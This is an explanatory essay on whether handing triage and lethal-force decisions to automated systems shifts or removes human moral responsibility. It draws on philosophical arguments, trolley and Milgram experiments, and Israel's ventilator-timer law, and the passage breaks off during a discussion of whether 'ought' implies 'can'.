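# Life-or-death choices, the person who carries them out, and whether handing them to an AI removes the responsibility

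## What is the argument about machines and the burden of life-or-death choices?

Doctors, soldiers and some public officials have to make choices that result in someone's death. In medicine the usual case is triage, which means sorting patients when there is too little treatment for everyone who needs it. In war it is the decision to fire. Automated systems can advise on such choices and, in some designs, make them. Philosophers, lawyers and military ethicists disagree about what happens to the burden of the choice when a person hands the choice to a machine. "Burden" can mean a feeling, a moral fact about the person, or the way other people treat that person, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings.

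Both sides start from roughly the same argument:

1. A person who makes or carries out a choice that costs a life feels its weight.
2. The person feels this weight because he or she is responsible for what happens.
3. An automated system feels nothing.
4. So when a person hands the choice to an automated system, the burden passes to someone else or to nobody.

Handing over, or delegation, means giving away the making of the choice. Someone who asks for advice and then decides has not delegated anything.

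These steps leave open whether the change is welcome. Some people conclude that machines should make these choices so that nobody has to suffer for them, while others conclude that machines must never make them because nobody would answer for the death. Each conclusion depends on a further premise about the value of the burden.

### The same premises, two conclusions

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, makes a case for handing some tragic choices to machines. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something morally owed. For example, a physician can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Danaher argues that whichever she saves, she is left with an obligation to the other, which philosophers call a moral remainder. If she passes the choice to another person, that person has the regret instead. He illustrates this with content moderators,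 who look at traumatic posts all day so that Facebook's users don't have to.

A machine could resolve the conflict without suffering. Danaher adds that the suffering is bad for people and often unfair, because a tragic choice may have no right answer, and it is then unjust to blame someone for the answer they gave. Delegating the choice to a machine creates a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although nobody meets the conditions. Danaher accepts this gap. He thinks delegation only brings relief if people stop tracing the outcome back to whoever delegated the choice.

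But he limits the claim to tragic choices where people have good grounds to trust the machine and to think that it engages with the moral trade-off. He adds that people who delegate too much may lose the habit of moral judgement, and that the advantage would vanish if a machine ever felt distress.

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, drew the opposite lesson in his 2013 report on lethal autonomous robots, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and should therefore not have powers of life and death over humans. On the view he set out, a human has to make the decision to use lethal force and "internalize (or assume responsibility for) the cost of each life lost". He argued that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, that overrides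 other considerations. It would be wrong even if the machines obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average, and even if the target were an enemy fighter.

In the bracketed part of that quotation, Heyns treats internalizing a cost and assuming responsibility for it as one thing, which is the second step of the argument. If it is possible to do one without the other, he is making two demands, and a weapon system might meet one and fail the other.

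Heyns adds the premise that this burden, which Danaher counts as a drawback, helps restrain killing. He argued that after the two world wars, the people who had personally made the central military decisions founded the United Nations to prevent another such war. He read the long absence of a global war since then as partly an effect of insisting on human responsibility for killing.

The Catholic Church has taken Heyns's side. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* rejected delegating the decision to use lethal force, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). In an earlier message, he complained that political and military leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" by leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, according to the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate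 even smallest signs of peace, hope*. This complaint differs from Heyns's fear of a vacuum in which nobody is responsible, because leaders can only shirk a responsibility they still have.

The remaining possibility is that the burden stays with the person, as Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral*. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another decade in reduced health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three other people. Adam consults a phone app that imitates the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow concludes that Adam has still made the decision, and that any remorse he later feels will be about his own choice, not the app's deliberations.

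Sparrow agrees that machines cannot feel remorse. He infers that the designers or users of AI are responsible for what it does, in war and on the roads as well as in Adam's case, and that this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high enough. So a person can accept the first three steps of the argument and reject the fourth. But Adam's app only advises, so someone could agree with Sparrow about this case and still think it would be different if the app had acted without Adam.

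### What the terms mean

Suppose that a hospital patient dies overnight because a syringe held ten times the right dose.

- *Felt weight* is what a person feels before, during and after making or carrying out a choice that costs a life, including dread, hesitation, guilt and regret. The nurse who gave the injection read the label, which was wrong, and had no way to know. She does not sleep for a week. (Bernard Williams called the regret of someone who caused a harm, even without fault, agent-regret.)
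- *Being responsible* means standing in a relation to an act or outcome that makes moral judgement of the person fitting, whatever anyone feels or says. A doctor whose shift had ended sat with the patient until the end and went home untroubled. Staying was her own doing and it is to her credit. She deserves no blame for it and owes nobody an explanation.
- *Being held responsible* is something other people do to a person: they blame, question or punish her, or make her pay. The newspapers name the ward manager and the hospital dismisses her. She was on leave, and she had left the ward in good order.
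- *Answerability* means owing an explanation for an act or outcome to those affected, with or without fault. The hospital's director took up the post that morning. He feels little and nobody has accused him of anything, but he owes the family an explanation.
- *Blameworthiness* means deserving blame. The pharmacist who filled the syringe skipped the final check because he wanted to go home. Nobody finds out, and he never thinks about it again.

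The pharmacist's case does not completely isolate blameworthiness. He can deserve blame without feeling the weight of what he did or being accused by anyone, but only if he is responsible. He also owes the family an explanation, even though they will never know to ask for one.

Philosophers make similar distinctions. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a school that separates attributability (an act reflects on someone's character), answerability, and accountability (praise, blame and sanction). The doctor who stayed is a case of attributability only. Some members of this school hope that where nobody can be blamed, answerability can close the apparent gap because somebody can still give an explanation. Da Silva doubts that this always works, since a family that wants redress may get a full explanation but no redress.

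Under strict liability, as Sparrow points out, the law can also hold one person responsible for what other people did. Responsibility can shift in a less orderly way in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Danaher takes up her example of automated driving, where the human user can be blamed for a crash instead of the companies that own and control the technology, even though the user typically had no say in how the system works.

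Deserving blame has conditions. Da Silva lists three that people ordinarily apply: causal control, relevant knowledge and an opportunity to act otherwise. An opportunity to act otherwise is part of what most people mean by control, so the list comes down to two questions about a person:

- Control: did what the person did make a difference to whether the harm happened, and could the person have done something else?
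- Knowledge: did the person know what the act would do, or should he or she have known?

The nurse had control but lacked knowledge, and the ward manager had neither. Ignorance is not an automatic excuse, however, if a person should have known. The same standard appears in the law of war, where a commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime if the commander "knew or should have known" that the subordinate was planning it and failed to prevent it, or failed to punish it afterwards. In the United Nations report, Heyns asked whether any commander would understand a robot's programming well enough for this rule to apply.

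Neither condition is about feelings. The pharmacist meets both and feels nothing, while the nurse feels terrible despite failing one. So the second step of the argument, that people feel the weight because they are responsible, needs more support than the fact that responsibility and the feeling often occur together.

### One ventilator and two patients

A hospital has one free-standing ventilator, a machine that breathes for patients who cannot breathe for themselves. The patient now on it has a 20% chance of survival, while a new arrival would have a 70% chance on it. Neither would survive without it.

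Doctors wrote about cases like this during the Covid-19 pandemic. In The New Atlantis' *The Impossible Ethics of Pandemic Triage*, a Mr Jones has the last ventilator in the intensive care unit, and a Mrs Smith, who is twenty years younger and in better health, will die without it. In *The Toughest Triage*, Truog, Mitchell and Daley (2020) explain why taking the machine away is so hard. Patients who depend fully on a ventilator usually die within minutes of losing it. In ordinary times, doctors withdraw ventilators because the patient or family asks, or because treatment has become futile. Neither reason applies here, since the first patient has not asked anyone to stop and a 20% chance does not make treatment futile.

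Moving the ventilator raises the expected number of survivors from 0.2 to 0.7. The average hides some of what makes the choice heavy. If the two patients' chances are independent, the possibilities are these:

| What moving the ventilator does | Probability |
|---|---|
| Saves the new arrival; the first patient would have died anyway | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% |
| Makes no difference; both would have died anyway | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% |
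| Saves the new arrival and costs the first patient a life he would have kept | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% |
| Costs the first patient a life he would have kept and saves nobody | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% |

Afterwards the staff will know whether the new arrival lived. They will never know whether the first patient would have.

The hospital could arrange the choice in four ways:

- (A) A clinician decides, and disconnects the first patient by hand.
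- (B) A machine recommends the move. The clinician confirms it and disconnects the patient.
- (C) The machine switches the supply from one patient to the other, unless the clinician vetoes this within ten seconds.
- (D) The machine acts alone, under a rule that the hospital adopted beforehand.

In (A), the clinician has all three burdens. She will probably feel the weight. She is responsible, since she controls what happens and knows what disconnecting the patient will do. The family or a court knows whom to question.

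Arrangement (B) is not delegation in the strict sense, because the machine only advises. Her control is unchanged, since nothing happens until she confirms. Her knowledge might change, because the 20% and the 70% may now come from a model that she cannot check. She might feel less weight with a recommendation to lean on, or more if she doubts it and confirms anyway. Other people might blame her less for following the machine than for deciding unaided, and more if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong. She might also show what psychologists call automation bias, which Danaher describes as deferring to a machine's recommendations to save effort. If she confirms every recommendation out of habit, (B) is close to delegation in practice.

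Arrangement (C) turns her act into an omission. Her role is a limited form of human oversight, in which a person monitors an automated system and can approve, correct or stop what it does. She can only veto, and ten seconds may be too short to learn anything that would justify a veto, so both her control and her knowledge are in doubt. She might feel less burdened because she does not act, or the burden might become the thought that she could have pressed the button. Others might still hold her just as responsible, since the log will record that she was present and did not intervene, and that could put her in Elish's crumple zone.

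With (D), the clinician at the bedside no longer takes part in the choice. If anyone has control and knowledge, it is the people who wrote the rule, built the machine and bought it. They knew that it would disconnect some patients, but not which ones. None of them need feel anything on the night it disconnects a patient, although a nurse who happens to be in the room may feel a great deal. The family could be left with nobody to give a public account of the harm, nobody to blame for it and nobody to pay damages. Danaher distinguishes these three problems, drawing on a European Commission report about driverless cars.

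Hospitals already have plans for something like (D), with people in the machine's place. Under New York's guidelines, as Truog and colleagues describe them, a triage officer or committee not involved in the patient's care applies exclusion criteria such as irreversible shock, ranks patients by a score of organ failure, and later takes the ventilator from those who are not improving. According to *Ethical Dilemmas in Covid-19 Medical Care*, supporters expected such plans to spare staff the moral distress of improvising these choices at the bedside. Truog and colleagues recommended a committee partly because it "removes the weight of these choices from any one individual", and they wanted a separate team to disconnect the ventilator. But their committee's members still share the burden, and they also have to tell the family. A machine in the committee's place might relieve the clinician just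 as well, but it would have no members to share the burden, and somebody else would have to talk to the family.

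## Does carrying out the act by hand make a person more responsible?

A choice that leads to another person's death can involve three jobs: making the decision, giving the order, and physically carrying it out. The clinician in arrangement (A) does all three. Under the plan Truog and colleagues recommended, a committee decides and a separate team disconnects the ventilator. A president who authorises an air strike decides and gives the order, and a crew he has never met releases the bomb.

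A machine can take over either the decision or the physical act. A timer can carry out a decision that people have already made, and a triage program can make a decision that a nurse then carries out. If performing the act brings responsibility of its own, a machine that only performs the act would relieve people of some responsibility, even if they still made every decision.

Many people feel that it does. Psychologists have studied this feeling by asking people what they find acceptable, measuring their physical reactions, and watching what they will do under orders. None of these methods measures responsibility directly.

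### Pushing a man and dropping him through a trap door

The best-known evidence comes from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, someone can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of sacrificing one to save five in the switch case and disapprove in the footbridge case.

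Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, tried to find out which feature of the footbridge case people react to. They proposed personal force, which an agent uses when the force that directly hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing someone with a pole counts as personal force, but shooting someone does not, because the explosion drives the bullet. Pulling a lever that drops a weight doesn't count either, because gravity moves the weight.

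About 600 people, recruited in public places in New York and Boston, each read one of four versions of the footbridge case. In all four, a man named Joe sends a workman with a heavy backpack down onto the tracks, where his body stops the trolley. Depending on the version, Joe pushes the workman by hand, pushes him with a pole, opens a trap door with a switch next to him, or opens it with a switch far away. Participants then rated how morally acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale.

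Neither distance nor touching the man made a significant difference. But people rated pushing him with the pole 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than using the nearby switch, a modest effect. A second set of cases gave a similar result. Five swimmers are drowning, and a speedboat can reach them only if it loses a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible), people on average rated pushing him out by hand 2.28, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbles off the back 3.3.

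Greene and colleagues then varied whether the harm was intended. Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in the way. In one version, Joe collides with him and knocks him to his death as a side effect of running. In the other, Joe has to push him aside. Both versions involve personal force, but people objected more to the push. They found the collision about as acceptable as cases in which Joe diverts the trolley from a distance. So personal force lowered the ratings only when Joe used it on purpose.

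In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and a large international team repeated the experiments in 45 countries. People in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries all rated using personal force as less acceptable. The interaction between personal force and intention was clear in the West, but the evidence for it elsewhere was inconclusive under the strictest exclusion rules. Those rules removed 80.6% of the 27,502 participants, many because they already knew such dilemmas. The effect of personal force remained when the researchers put those people back.

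### The body's reaction to pretend harm

*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) examined what it is like to do such a thing oneself, rather than rate an imaginary Joe. Participants acted out violence that they knew to be harmless. They hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer, though the shin was really a pipe under a trouser leg. They also hit a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in the experimenter's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third did harmless things with similar movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf.

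The researchers measured the resistance to blood flow in participants' blood vessels, which rises as the vessels narrow under stress. In the minute before each act, this resistance rose by an average of 75 units among those about to do the pretend violence, 34 among those about to watch it, and 29 among those about to do something harmless. The gap was already present before the first act.

If people only dreaded the thought of someone getting hurt, watching the violence should have been as stressful as doing it. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people also have an aversion to the action itself, which they probably learn because such movements usually go with a victim's distress. The physiological analysis left out a third of the 108 participants, mostly because of equipment failures and errors. Although the blood vessels of those who had done the violence reacted more, they reported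 no more negative feeling afterwards than those who had watched.

This aversion would be a poor guide to how much harm an act does. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb may not trigger the aversion, because neither movement looks or feels like hurting anyone. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had this problem in mind when he proposed that a president should have to kill one person by hand to get the nuclear codes. People can still be distressed by harm they cause with an easy movement, as some drone crews are.

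### Milgram's learner comes closer

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the most famous experiments on harming people under orders, at Yale in 1961 and 1962. He told each participant to act as a "teacher" and give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage in steps to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. An experimenter stood by and told the participant to go on.

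Milgram ran more than twenty versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets. These are the ones that bear on who does what, and from how far away:

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, does not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
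| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Participant reads out the questions and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Participant gives the shocks and chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

People were less willing to continue as the learner came closer, and almost everyone continued when someone else pressed the switch. Textbooks tend to leave out the last two rows. Participants in the bottom row used the same switch as in the standard version, but nobody ordered them to raise the voltage, and only one reached the maximum. Having an order to follow apparently made at least as much difference as having to press the switch oneself.

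In the version with the intermediary, Milgram's accomplice gave the shocks and kept going, so participants had someone else's example as well as an easier job. In another version, accomplices pressed the participant to continue but he gave the shocks himself, and 29 of 40 (72.5%) went to the end. This suggests that the influence of other people explains part of the 92.5% obedience rate in the intermediary version and the indirect role explains some of the rest, but the samples of 40 are too small to show how much each contributed.

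Later critics found bigger problems with Milgram's experiments. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and that recordings show the experimenter going well beyond his scripted prompts. If some versions were harder to believe than others, that would explain some of the difference in obedience between them. According to Medical Xpress (2024), Tomasz Grzyb, who worked on a newer Polish study of distance and obedience, objected that Milgram compared versions he had run at different times. The textbook author Myers notes that scholars who went through Milgram's archive also report that participants were more distressed, and less fully debriefed, than he had suggested. The general pattern is still plausible, partly because it agrees with the other experiments, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

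### Does the difference matter morally?

All this is good evidence that people find it harder to kill with their hands and judge it more harshly. These reactions could still be a quirk of human psychology with no moral importance.

Greene and colleagues lean toward the view that it has no moral importance whose muscles supply the force. If that is right, and if people's usual reactions to the trolley cases depend on whose muscles supplied the force, then those reactions are bad evidence for the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. Philosophers have often used the trolley cases to support it. It fits the usual reactions, since the man on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley and the man on the side track is not.

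The experiments support the first of those premises. The second is a moral claim, but it is hard to deny. If Joe murdered a rival by opening a trap door instead of pushing him, nobody would think that gave him an excuse.

A defender of double effect can reply that people were responding to intention, since personal force only mattered when Joe used it deliberately. On this view, physical force just makes the intention more vivid. The evidence for this is mixed. Greene and colleagues included two cases in which Joe diverts the trolley onto a loop of track that leads back to the five. In one, a man's body stops the trolley, so his death is a means. In the other, a heavy weight behind him stops it, so his death is a side effect. People rated the two cases about the same, which counts against the idea that they were tracking intention. But when the researchers reanalysed 19 older dilemmas, intention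 did matter without personal force. Harm as a side effect averaged 4.25 on the seven-point scale, and harm as a means averaged 3.58. With personal force, the gap was wider, with averages of 4.53 and 2.92.

Another reply is that pushing the man is wrong because it uses him as a thing, a brake. That may be a good reason to object to the footbridge case, but it can't explain why the pole is worse than the trap door, because Joe uses the man's body as a brake in both. At most it explains why people rated even the trap door only about 5 out of 9.

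The distinction between doing harm and allowing it doesn't separate these cases either. Its defenders usually say that people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be rescued. But Joe acts in every version, so the distinction only separates him from a bystander who does nothing while the trolley hits the five. Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that people condemn acts more than omissions because a person who acts seems to have caused the harm and to have intended it. Cause and intention are relevant to responsibility, but a person can also choose to do nothing, knowing who will die and being able to prevent it.

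These replies are all about how wrong an act is, not how responsible the person is for it. The previous section gave two conditions for deserving blame, control and knowledge. Joe meets both as fully with the trap door as with the pole, because either way he could leave the man alone and he knows what will happen if he doesn't. If pushing is worse, Joe is responsible for a worse act when he pushes, but he is no more responsible for it than he would be for using the trap door.

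Acting by hand might still matter in two ways. First, if Cushman and colleagues are right, a person who pushes has to overcome an inner resistance that a person at a switch may never feel, and overcoming it may reveal something about his character. Second, a person who is pushing can usually stop. He can feel the man struggle and hear him plead, while somebody who has opened a trap door can do nothing more. Greene and colleagues mention this possible "dynamic interaction between agent and victim" as another way to interpret their results. It would be a real difference in control and knowledge, but it doesn't depend on using muscles, since a drone operator with a clear picture and an abort button would have the same advantages and a man who shoves somebody from behind in the dark would not.

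### The person who orders and the person who obeys

Judged by the same two conditions, someone who orders a killing is normally as responsible as the person who performs it. A commander who orders soldiers to shoot a prisoner knows what the order is for, intends the death, and could have chosen not to give it, in which case the prisoner would have lived.

A commander who orders a killing is responsible for the death even though the soldier freely chooses to obey, because that choice is what the commander was trying to bring about. It would be different if the soldier had misunderstood the order or gone beyond it. Both can be fully responsible for the same death, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide among themselves.

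A commander who orders a soldier to kill an innocent prisoner can be more responsible than the soldier. The soldier may not know that the prisoner is innocent, or may be acting under a threat to his own life. Similarly, a nurse who gives a fatal injection from a mislabelled syringe deserves less blame than the pharmacist who mislabelled it, even though the pharmacist never entered the room.

The person who carries out the act adds a last chance to refuse. Milgram designed his experiments around this chance. In *Obedience to Authority*, he wrote that every act of disobedience has a "moment of decisive action", and that all the thinking beforehand is speculation. In the version where the learner cried out from the next room, 15 of the 40 participants refused to continue. When somebody else gave the shocks, only three refused.

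This chance also makes the performer responsible despite the order. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* recalls the Nuremberg trial of the SS killing squads, where the judge asked a defendant named Seibert whether he would shoot his own parents if a superior ordered it. Seibert said he would not, which ruined the defence because it meant that he still had a choice when given an order. Milgram tested something similar by having participants bring a friend or relative to be the learner, and only 3 of 20 went to 450 volts.

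A chance to refuse is useful only if the person carrying out the act knows enough to use it and refusing changes the outcome. A soldier whom the commander can replace in a minute has less power to prevent the death, though he can still avoid taking part in it. Refusing can also do harm. If a hospital committee has fairly decided to move the only ventilator to a second patient with a 70% chance of survival, a technician who won't disconnect the first patient may cause the second to die. But the technician may also notice something the committee missed, such as the first patient starting to breathe on his own. A device that automatically carries out the committee's decision removes this check unless someone designs another.

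### Switching off and never switching on

Doctors have long argued about a case in which the physical act seems to determine how responsible the doctor is. A dying man doesn't want a ventilator. If he says so beforehand, his doctor doesn't connect him and he dies. If he says so after a week on the ventilator, his doctor has to disconnect him. Withholding the treatment looks like allowing a death, and withdrawing it looks like causing one.

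Law and medical ethics in most Western countries treat withdrawing a ventilator the same as never starting one. In both cases the patient has the same illness and the same wish, and he dies because he can't breathe. If doctors could never withdraw a ventilator, they might also hesitate to try one on a patient it could help.

It isn't obvious that switching off a ventilator is killing. If a patient's nephew slips into the ward and unplugs the machine to get his inheritance, he has killed his uncle. But when a doctor unplugs it at the patient's request, many philosophers would say that she has stopped giving help and let him die of his illness. The hand movement is the same in both cases, but the doctor was providing the treatment and the patient was entitled to refuse it.

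That is also why triage is harder, since the patient with a 20% chance hasn't refused anything. Moving the ventilator might still be right, but nobody can justify it by saying he consented. It would need just as much justification if the doctors could do it without touching him.

### Israel's timer

Israeli law distinguishes between withholding treatment and withdrawing it. Patients there could refuse a ventilator but could not ask doctors to disconnect one, as Ravitsky explains in *Timers on ventilators* (2005). In 2000, the health minister set up a committee of 59 doctors, lawyers, philosophers and clergy to write a law on the care of dying patients. Its chairman, Avraham Steinberg, was a doctor and an Orthodox rabbi. Parliament passed the law in December 2005.

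The reasoning came largely from halacha, Jewish religious law. As the committee understood it, halacha doesn't require anyone to prolong a dying person's suffering, but it forbids any action that deliberately shortens a life, even out of mercy. Both the end and the means have to be permissible. Some members disagreed and saw no difference in principle between withholding a treatment and withdrawing it. They accepted the timer as a compromise that would give patients what they asked for.

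Israel's *Dying Patient Law, 2005* applies to people with an incurable condition who will probably die within six months even with treatment. It bars anyone from withdrawing "continuous" treatment, such as a ventilator, if that could cause the patient's death, even if a competent patient asks them to. But it lets doctors decide not to renew "cyclical" treatment, which comes in separate rounds, so a dying patient may refuse the next session of dialysis.

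The timer gets around this because a treatment that is continuous by nature counts as cyclical if doctors plan in advance to give it in cycles, using suitable technology. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes euthanasia bill*, the model was the Sabbath clock, which observant Jews use to turn electrical devices on and off on days when they may not do so themselves. The ventilator would run for 24 hours at a time, with a red light or an alarm after 12. The patient or a representative could ask for an extension at any point. If the patient didn't want one, the machine would stop at the end of the cycle.

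The law also says that if continuous treatment stops by accident, doctors don't have to restart it, provided that the patient's wishes and condition meet the law's other requirements. So if a ventilator breaks down, the doctor may leave it off, even though the law would have forbidden her to switch it off a minute earlier, when the patient's wishes were the same.

The timer also had a psychological purpose. Steinberg said that even supporters of active euthanasia admit that medical staff don't like turning off a respirator themselves, according to BioEdge's *Israeli Countdown to Death*. It is unclear whether hospitals ever used the timers. Mordechai Halperin, the ethicist in charge of implementing the law, expected only a few patients to ask for one, according to another BioEdge report. More than a decade later, Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2018) still described legal limits on withdrawing ventilation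 and doctors who struggled to apply the rules.

### Does setting a timer differ from switching off?

Some timers do not make the person who sets them any less responsible. Someone who sets a bomb to explode tomorrow is as much a murderer as someone who detonates it today, because he controls what happens, knows what the bomb will do, and has planned the delay. Similarly, if a doctor fitted a timer to a ventilator that was already running continuously, just so that it would stop that night, she would be switching it off after a delay.

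The Israeli timer was meant to be different, because the doctors plan the cycles in advance. On this view, a doctor who starts a 24-hour cycle gives the patient a day of breathing he wouldn't otherwise have had. When the day ends, she declines to give him another, as she might with dialysis, but takes nothing away from him. The bomber's victims, by contrast, would have lived if he had done nothing.

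This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what one compares the timer with. A 24-hour cycle is better for the patient than no ventilator at all, but the hospital could have used an ordinary ventilator, and instead somebody has arranged for this one to stop. Someone who believes that God forbids the act of stopping a ventilator has a reason to care about this arrangement, and so does a legislator who wants a clear line against active killing. For anyone else, whether the patient has refused treatment seems to matter much more than how the ventilator stops. Most people would not blame a doctor for switching it off by hand if the patient had refused further treatment, and using a timer does not excuse the doctor if he hadn't.

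Suppose the hospital's only ventilator has a timer and stops at the end of each cycle unless someone renews it. The patient with a 20% chance is on it and wants to go on living. The alarm sounds after 12 hours, but the doctor ignores it because she wants the machine for the new arrival. Nobody touches him, and the ventilator stops at the end of the cycle. Whether or not her choice was right, she is as responsible for it as if she had disconnected him herself, because she knew what would happen and could have renewed the cycle.

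An ordinary ventilator keeps running if the staff forget about it, while one on a timer stops unless somebody resets the timer. A patient who has changed his mind but can't make himself understood is safer with the ordinary one. So a hospital that installs timers takes on a duty to make sure somebody hears the alarm and asks the patient what he wants.

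## What is the weight that people feel, and how heavy is it?

People who cause a death often feel terrible about it, even if they did nothing wrong or chose the best option they had. Some philosophers think that a person who feels this way has understood something true about what they did, while others think the feeling is just a painful side effect of being a decent person. Doctors and psychologists have mostly asked how many people suffer, how badly and for how long.

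### The lorry driver

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that ethical life was too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). In his essay "Moral Luck" (1976), he imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014), Sussman names the driver Larry and describes him as sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him.

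Everyone who hears about the accident will wish it hadn't happened. Williams argued that the driver's regret is different because he regrets something he did, and called this agent-regret. A passenger in the cab might be just as upset but couldn't feel it. Agent-regret often comes with a wish to make amends, so Larry may want to do something for the family himself even if an insurance company will pay them. His friends will tell him it wasn't his fault, and they should, but Williams thought people would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

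The feeling is hard to classify, and Sussman asks whether it is rational. If guilt involves thinking that one has done wrong, Larry shouldn't feel guilty, because he hasn't. Ordinary regret doesn't fit either, since his passenger could feel it too.

Grief may be a better comparison. A woman whose brother has died has a reason to grieve that a stranger doesn't, even if she doesn't think anyone did anything wrong. Larry is connected to the child's death in a way his passenger isn't, so it seems reasonable for him to feel differently.

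None of this makes Larry blameworthy. Suppose another driver came down the same road an hour earlier, just as carefully, and no child ran out. The two drivers differ only in luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* defines moral luck as luck that makes a moral difference. Many people think luck should never make one, so they would object to blaming Larry more than the other driver. But they can accept that he has more to feel bad about, and perhaps that he has a reason to visit the child's parents.

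Larry didn't choose to hit anyone, but a doctor who moves a ventilator from one patient to another does it on purpose and thinks it is right. She can't explain her feelings afterwards as regret about an accident.

### The duty that loses

In an earlier essay, "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams asked whether a conflict between two duties is more like a conflict between beliefs or a conflict between desires. Someone who believes a meeting is on Tuesday, and then learns it is on Wednesday, drops the first belief and doesn't miss it. Someone who wants to live near her parents and also wants a job on another continent can satisfy only one of these desires, and the other may trouble her for years, because it wasn't a mistake.

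Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. He used the example of Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Agamemnon might lie awake at night even if he was sure he had to do it. Deciding that one duty mattered more didn't cancel the other. The moral remainder is whatever is left of the duty he didn't perform.

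In the ventilator case, the clinician can point out that the new arrival has a much better chance of surviving. But the first patient needs the machine as much as he did before and has done nothing to lose his claim to it. If Williams is right, the clinician may still owe him something, such as treating his breathlessness, staying with him and telling his family honestly why he died.

### Jim and the captives

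Williams returned to such feelings in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. Utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone's well-being. Williams imagined Jim, a botanist who arrives in a small South American town and finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the other nineteen go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept.

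A utilitarian would say that Jim obviously should shoot. Williams thought this was probably the right answer, but not obviously so. If Jim refuses, Pedro is the one who kills the captives, and Williams thought each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, rather than for what he fails to stop others from doing. Someone who judges acts only by their outcomes can't account for this difference.

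Williams also argued, against utilitarianism, that people can't treat their own moral feelings as just unpleasant sensations, because these feelings are part of how they tell right from wrong. If shooting is right, a utilitarian would have to call Jim's horror at pulling the trigger irrational, or at most a small harm to Jim compared with nineteen lives.

That is true up to a point, but people can also have such feelings about harmless acts. In the experiment by Cushman and colleagues, people's blood vessels narrowed before they smacked a doll against a table. Jim's horror is good evidence that shooting a captive is terrible to have to do, but much weaker evidence that he should refuse. Williams didn't claim that he should refuse.

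### Dirty hands

The American political theorist Michael Walzer made a stronger claim in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973). He described a politician who comes to power promising peace. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, and the politician's forces have caught a rebel leader who probably knows where. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

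Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order but would still have done something wrong. So the politician should feel guilty, and people can recognise him as a good man by his guilt. A ruthless politician would give the same order without feeling guilty, and somebody who cared only about his own innocence would refuse.

Walzer didn't think feeling guilty was enough, because a leader could suffer in private and go unpunished. He preferred the example of the assassins in an Albert Camus play who kill for a cause they think is just and then accept execution. He admitted that nobody has the authority to punish a politician in a similar way. So Walzer saw the politician's guilt as a reason for other people to hold him responsible, while Williams didn't think the same about the lorry driver's feelings.

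The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues in *Moral Failure* (2015) that people can face situations in which they fail morally whatever they do. Danaher, whose case for delegating tragic choices rests partly on her work, explains that she separates these dilemmas from ordinary moral conflicts, in which one obligation can override and cancel the other. Someone who breaks a lunch date to drive a neighbour to hospital, for example, has probably done nothing wrong. In a dilemma, neither obligation overrides the other, so a physician who has time to save only one of two patients fails the one who dies, even if no physician could have done better.

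This kind of failure need not deserve blame, since blame usually requires that the person could have avoided it. The physician could choose which patient to fail, but she couldn't avoid failing one of them.

### Can somebody have a duty to do the impossible?

Many philosophers reject such dilemmas because they think "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. As Danaher sets out the objection, the physician can't save both patients, so she has no obligation to save both, and the dilemma isn't real.

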